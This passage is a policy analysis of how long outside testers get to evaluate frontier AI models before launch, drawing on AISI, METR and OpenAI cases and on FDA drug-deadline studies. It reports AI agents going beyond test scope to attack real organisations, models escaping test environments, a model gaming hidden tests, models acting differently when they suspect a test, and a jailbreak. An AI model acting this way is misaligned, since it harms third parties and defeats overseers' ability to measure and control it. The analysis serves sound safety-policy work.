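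The longest windows in the table are not really comparable. METR's four weeks were not tied to any particular model's launch, and AISI spent its three months attacking OpenAI's safeguards rather than measuring what GPT-5 could do.

Half a dozen cases are too few to establish how long testers typically get. Developers also have reason to publicise long testing periods, and their critics short ones. None of these figures comes from CAISI. Some important tests have been very short, but nobody outside the institutes and the companies can say how many.

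### Reports of rushed testing at OpenAI

In 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving safety testers days with its new models, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One tester called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. The comparison with GPT-4 is a little unfair, because in 2023 testers were still inventing their methods and had little automation, but automation alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

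The New York Times reported on 29 September 2026, in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, that two employees had emailed top executives to say they feared nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move forward as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no new security measures. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations.

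OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every security report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns, and acts promptly when outside researchers report flaws. Pusateri also conceded that OpenAI needs to improve its security faster and said it had slowed some of its AI development, according to Yang's (2026) summary of the article for the Chinese news site DoNews.

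The reporters saw the messages, so this is stronger evidence than testers' recollections. It shows that a release date determined how fast OpenAI tested. However, the two employees were worried about security rather than accuracy. A badly monitored test can measure a model's hacking ability accurately and still let the model attack someone's computer. The report also concerns OpenAI's own tests, so it isn't direct evidence of how AISI or CAISI perform when time is short.

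### What a tester loses

Short deadlines most obviously limit elicitation, because a tester with three days may have time to try only one set of prompts and tools. AISI found that better prompting greatly improved Mythos 5's score on one of its tests. A tester who stopped before making that improvement would have reported that the model was much less capable.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* shows that a model's test results can depend on how much work testers let it do. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete its 32-step network attack. It gave the model ten attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The model completed an average of 22 steps. Its results were still improving when it reached the token limit, so AISI expected better results with a higher limit.

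Three of the ten attempts succeeded. If each had a 30% chance of success, a tester with time for only three attempts would have had a 34% chance of seeing no complete attack. In that case, the report would have described a model that gets partway through a network and stops, which would worry a hospital's security staff much less.

A hurried tester may also be unable to explain a failure. Mythos Preview did not complete a second simulation, designed around industrial control equipment, because it got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers. AISI therefore could not tell whether the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. With more time, a tester could start the model past the point where it got stuck and test that directly.

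Rushed testing can also overstate a model's abilities. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In some cases the model exploited its submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. The final measurement depended heavily on how METR detected the cheating and scored those attempts. A tester without time to look for cheating might have accepted the raw scores and overestimated the model's abilities.

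Tests also contain mistakes, and finding them takes time. In the hacking exercise that led to AISI's July 2026 incident, some agents got a wrongly configured prompt and concluded that they could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. AISI has since added checks that its tasks are correctly specified and solvable. A team with four days before a launch would be tempted to skip those checks.

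### How many runs it takes to see rare behaviour

The July exercise also shows that a small test can easily miss something important. AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models, according to its *Incident Report*. In ten runs, an AI agent went outside the scope of the test and acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. Nine of those ten were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

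Nine out of 43 is about 21%. If every run of Mythos 5 had that chance of going out of scope, a tester who did five runs would have missed the behaviour 31% of the time, since 0.79 multiplied by itself five times is about 0.31. A tester who did ten runs would have missed it about 10% of the time. Rarer behaviour needs far more runs:

| True rate of the behaviour | Missed in 5 runs | Missed in 10 runs | Missed in 43 runs | Missed in 300 runs |
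|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 31% | 10% | Almost never | Almost never |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 11% | Almost never |
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 65% | 5% |

A behaviour that appears in only 1% of runs can still matter, because a popular model may carry out millions of tasks a day. A test of 43 runs, the number AISI used, would miss such a behaviour about two times in three.

These calculations assume that the runs are independent, that each has the same chance of going wrong, and that the tester notices when one does. The July runs were not independent, because one agent left instructions and accounts online that later agents found and used. They also did not have the same chance of going wrong, because the faulty prompt affected only some of them. When bad runs cluster, a small batch is more likely to contain none of them, so the real chance of missing the behaviour was probably higher than the table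 shows.

The 21% is also uncertain. Even if the 43 runs had been independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%, and the chance of missing the behaviour in ten runs could be anywhere from 30% down to about 1%. Red Sky Alliance, a cybersecurity group, notes that AISI describes its figure as a count, not a rate. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere, because it had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters.

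Noticing the behaviour was the hardest part. AISI discovered the problem when its security staff spotted unusual data leaving a test system, not from the scores. It then spent hours and days reviewing the runs with software and experts. A rushed tester who recorded only whether each agent solved the challenge could have done all 122 runs and missed the incident.

Running a model many times need not take long, because a tester that can pay for the computing power can start many runs at once. All the out-of-scope actions took place within four days. A short window therefore limits the time for reading the runs more than it limits their number. A poorly funded institute may learn less in 30 days than a well-funded one does in ten.

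### Early versions and models that suspect a test

A longer testing window has a drawback if the developer is still training the model. A tester who receives such a model six weeks before launch will examine a different version from the one customers eventually use. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* describes an AISI report that found a substantial gap in abilities between the early version of Mythos Preview it first tested and the final version. Even an accurate test of the early version would have given a misleading picture of the final product.

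Testers therefore need some of their time near the end of development, with a version the developer no longer plans to change. AISI tested a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, for example. If the developer retrains the model after such a test, the tester has to repeat at least some of the work to know whether the results still apply.

Testing how a model tends to behave takes longer than testing what it can do. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* explains that an ability test checks whether a model can do something, while an alignment test has to establish whether it will. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or may treat a dangerous action as part of a game. The tester then has to vary the scenario, make it more realistic and see whether the behaviour changes, and each new version needs its own set of runs.

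The July incident raised this difficulty. In its first report, AISI said the evidence was mixed and it could not be certain when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world. It published a fuller investigation on 23 October, 87 days after it discovered the problem.

Anthropic had a similar problem in separate incidents, when it told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access but had mistakenly connected it to the open internet. Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate, with access to transcripts and staff, for an initial eight weeks that the two sides can extend. An investigation of real incidents covers more ground than a routine test, but if METR needs eight weeks to work out why a model misbehaved, a tester with less than a week before a launch can't realistically answer that kind of question.

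### Drugs approved just before a deadline

There are too few public AI tests to compare long testing windows with short ones. Researchers could make a similar comparison for medicines because the FDA works to deadlines and everyone can see which drugs later cause problems.

Before 1992 the FDA could take as long as it liked to review a new drug. That year Congress let it collect fees from drug companies to hire more reviewers, in return for meeting time limits on nine out of ten applications. The limit was six months for important new treatments and 12 months for most others. Congress cut the 12-month limit to ten months in 1997. If the FDA missed its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

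Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008 that about 14% of drugs the FDA had approved near a deadline later needed the strongest type of safety warning or left the market, compared with 3% of other drugs. The FDA challenged the data, and Carpenter admitted missing four or five warnings but said the FDA's records had gaps too. The corrected figures were 15% and 5%, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

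Calculated from those rounded percentages, the odds ratio fell from about 5.3 to about 3.4 after the correction. (The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another.) The corrected study compared 88 drugs that the FDA approved near a deadline with 226 others. Only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second were dangerous, so four or five missing warnings make a large difference to the result.

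Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, returned to the question with more data. They first checked that the deadlines changed when the FDA made decisions, using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Once the six-month deadline applied, an important new drug that was still waiting was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the likelihood had fallen nearly twelvefold. Drugs from before the deadlines showed no such surge.

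They then compared the safety records of 337 drugs. The study counted a drug as near-deadline if the FDA approved it in the last two months before its limit, and took account of the disease it treated, whether it was a priority drug and how experienced its maker was. Near-deadline drugs had higher odds of three outcomes:

| Later event | Odds ratio for near-deadline drugs |
|---|---|
| New warning of the strongest type | 3.27 |
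| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 |
| Maker stops selling a form of the drug | 1.54 (not statistically significant) |

For example, if 5% of other drugs got a new warning, an odds ratio of 3.27 would mean that about 15% of near-deadline drugs got one. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the FDA hurried the last stage of its work, when it discusses a drug's risks and decides what the label should say.

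Doubtful drugs may take longer to review, which would make them more likely both to reach the deadline and to cause trouble later. To address this, Carpenter and colleagues also compared near-deadline drugs with drugs that had spent a similar time under review before the limits existed, and got similar results. In *Time Enough for Safety*, FDA staff Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli said that the 2012 data contained clear errors and that the analysis had left out obvious explanations. After correcting for both, they found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant.

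A separate study in the medical journal *JAMA* also supports Carpenter's side. It followed 222 new treatments that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 and found that approval near the deadline was associated with more safety problems (Brennan, 2017, *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*).

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, got around the objection about doubtful drugs by looking at informal deadlines, such as the end of the year, which have nothing to do with how long a drug has been waiting. Regulators in the United States, the EU, Japan, China and South Korea gave 18.6% of their approvals in December, compared with 8.3% if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Drugs approved in these busy periods were later associated with more hospital stays, life-threatening reactions and deaths. The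 drugs approved in December did not appear to be more complicated or novel than others.

Cohen and colleagues also explain why officials in a hurry might approve a drug rather than reject it. Everyone can see an approval immediately, while the harm from a bad one may take years to appear. A developer choosing a launch date is in much the same position. But the researchers couldn't measure how many patients benefited from getting a drug sooner, so they can't show that rushed approvals did more harm than good overall.

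Deadlines probably make some drug decisions worse, though the size of the effect is still disputed. There is reason to expect a bigger effect in AI, because FDA reviewers study trials the company has already finished, so a deadline shortens only the review, while AI testers have to run their experiments within the testing window. However, AISI and CAISI don't decide whether a model goes on sale, so they have less reason to persuade themselves to reach a favorable conclusion.

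### Whether better tests would change releases

A short testing window matters to the public only if someone would have acted on what a longer one found. A few cases involve both the timing of tests and a decision about release, but they are hard to interpret.

*ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that the White House cleared the wide launch of GPT-5.6 in July 2026 only after technical testing and discussions with OpenAI's executives. So officials can delay a launch to make time for a test. It isn't clear whether a quicker test would have led them to a different decision.

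Anthropic's Fable 5 was shut down three days after launch, even though its safeguards had been tested with thousands of hours of attacks. More time might not have prevented this. An extra week might have turned up the jailbreak that worried officials, but Anthropic considered it minor and might have launched the model anyway.

The benefit of a full test over a rushed one depends on how developers respond to the results. Suppose, as an invented example, that one frontier model in 20 has a serious flaw. A full test finds it 90% of the time and a rushed test 60%, and developers who are told of such a flaw delay the launch half the time. Replacing rushed tests with full ones would then delay another 0.75% of launches. If developers released 20 frontier models a year, that would be about one launch every seven years. If they always delayed after such a finding, it would be about one every three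 years.

Stopping one launch in seven years could still justify longer testing windows if the model's flaw would have helped someone make a biological weapon. But longer windows do little good if the developer ignores the results.

### What extra time can't fix

Defenders of short windows can argue that software now does work that used to take people weeks. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that after the July incident, AISI scanned about 40,000 old test transcripts, containing close to four million messages, for behaviour it had missed. A person reading one transcript every ten minutes would need more than three working years to do the same. If AISI can scan a new model's transcripts this way during testing, it can do more in a week now than it could in a week in 2024.

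Automation helps less with work that depends on people. Software can't shorten a study in which volunteers spend several weeks trying to learn laboratory skills with a model's help. Experts also have to check what the software flags, and someone has to invent new tasks when the old ones become too easy for models.

METR estimated that Mythos Preview could succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, with a plausible range from 8.5 to 55 hours. The range was wide because the model was reaching the limits of METR's test suite. Another month with the same tasks would probably have narrowed it only slightly. METR needed harder tasks, which it could have prepared before the testing period began.

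Some dangers may appear only when people start using a model for real work. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before it let its staff use Mythos Preview widely as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most concerning behaviours emerged only afterwards, in monitored internal use. The institute still considers testing before deployment necessary, but it wants developers and governments to rely more on releasing models in stages, monitoring them live, handling incidents well and renewing permission at intervals.

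This example can also support the opposite conclusion. Anthropic acknowledged that long tasks on networked computers were hard to test thoroughly in a short time, and 24 hours is very short. A two-week review might have caught some of the behaviour before staff relied on the model. Other behaviours may have depended on the variety of real work, which no test could reproduce.

Testing can continue after release, and it often finds problems. AISI discovered Mythos 5's out-of-scope behaviour seven weeks after the model's launch, during an exercise with no launch deadline. Red Sky Alliance reports that Anthropic's own review of 141,006 past evaluation runs found another serious case involving the same model. An outside tester is unlikely to do that many runs before a release.

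Late discovery was tolerable in that case because only approved users had Mythos 5. The argument for relying on later tests works best for models that a developer keeps on its own computers and releases gradually. If a developer publishes a model's weights, testing before release is its only chance to find a serious flaw in time.

### Minimum windows

A minimum window would guarantee testers a certain number of days before a release. The EU's code comes closest to setting one, but it gives 20 business days only as an example. The 30 days in Trump's June order are only a maximum.

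An institute could manage to spend twenty business days testing every frontier model. If developers released 20 models a year, testers would be working on an average of 1.6 models at a time, assuming about 250 working days a year, and on more when several developers launched together. How much the testing delayed a release would depend on how much of it could overlap with the developer's own final work.

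The rule would have to specify when the testing period starts. If it starts when the developer sends a password, a week of technical problems leaves the tester with a week less to test. A better starting point would be when the tester confirms that it has working access to both the helpful-only version and the public one, with enough computing power for the planned runs. The rule also needs to reserve the last few days for the version that the developer will release, and to give testers more time if the developer changes the model substantially after that.

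A fixed testing period would be too long for some models and too short for others. A better design, suggested by AISI's 2024 tiers, would guarantee the tester two weeks, say, and a right to two more if early results are worrying. Developers would be least willing to grant extra time after worrying results, so a voluntary agreement would probably have to settle the extension before testing began. The tester should also have to state in advance which results would trigger it, because otherwise a developer could fairly complain that it can't plan a launch.

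The drug studies suggest that legislators should be wary of reassuring developers by promising a decision within a fixed time, because a deadline puts the tester under the kind of pressure the FDA faced. A minimum testing period, by contrast, protects the tester. If a law lets a model go on sale after 20 days unless the tester objects, unfinished tests will pile up as the deadline nears and then count as approval. The law could instead let the tester report that its work is incomplete, and limit how many people may use the model until testing is finished.

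Cohen and colleagues propose a similar "holding tank" for drugs, in which regulators would take a second look at some approvals from busy periods before making them final. AI developers already release some models to approved users first, as Anthropic did with its Mythos models. A tester could use the weeks between that stage and the general release to finish its work, and the developer would have some customers in the meantime. A model that anyone can download would still need its full test before the first release.

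Another approach is to give outsiders continuous access, so that there is no fixed testing window. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced that it would host staff from four AI safety and research organisations as "embedded assessors". Sam Altman had said that outside researchers would get "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive and that many safety researchers think it falls far short of the promise.

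Permanent access would let testers learn a developer's systems and prepare their tasks long before a launch. Those parts of the work suffer most in a five-day window. Testers would still need time with the finished model. They would also depend on the company for daily access, and might find it harder to insist on a delay than an institute with an agreed number of testing days.
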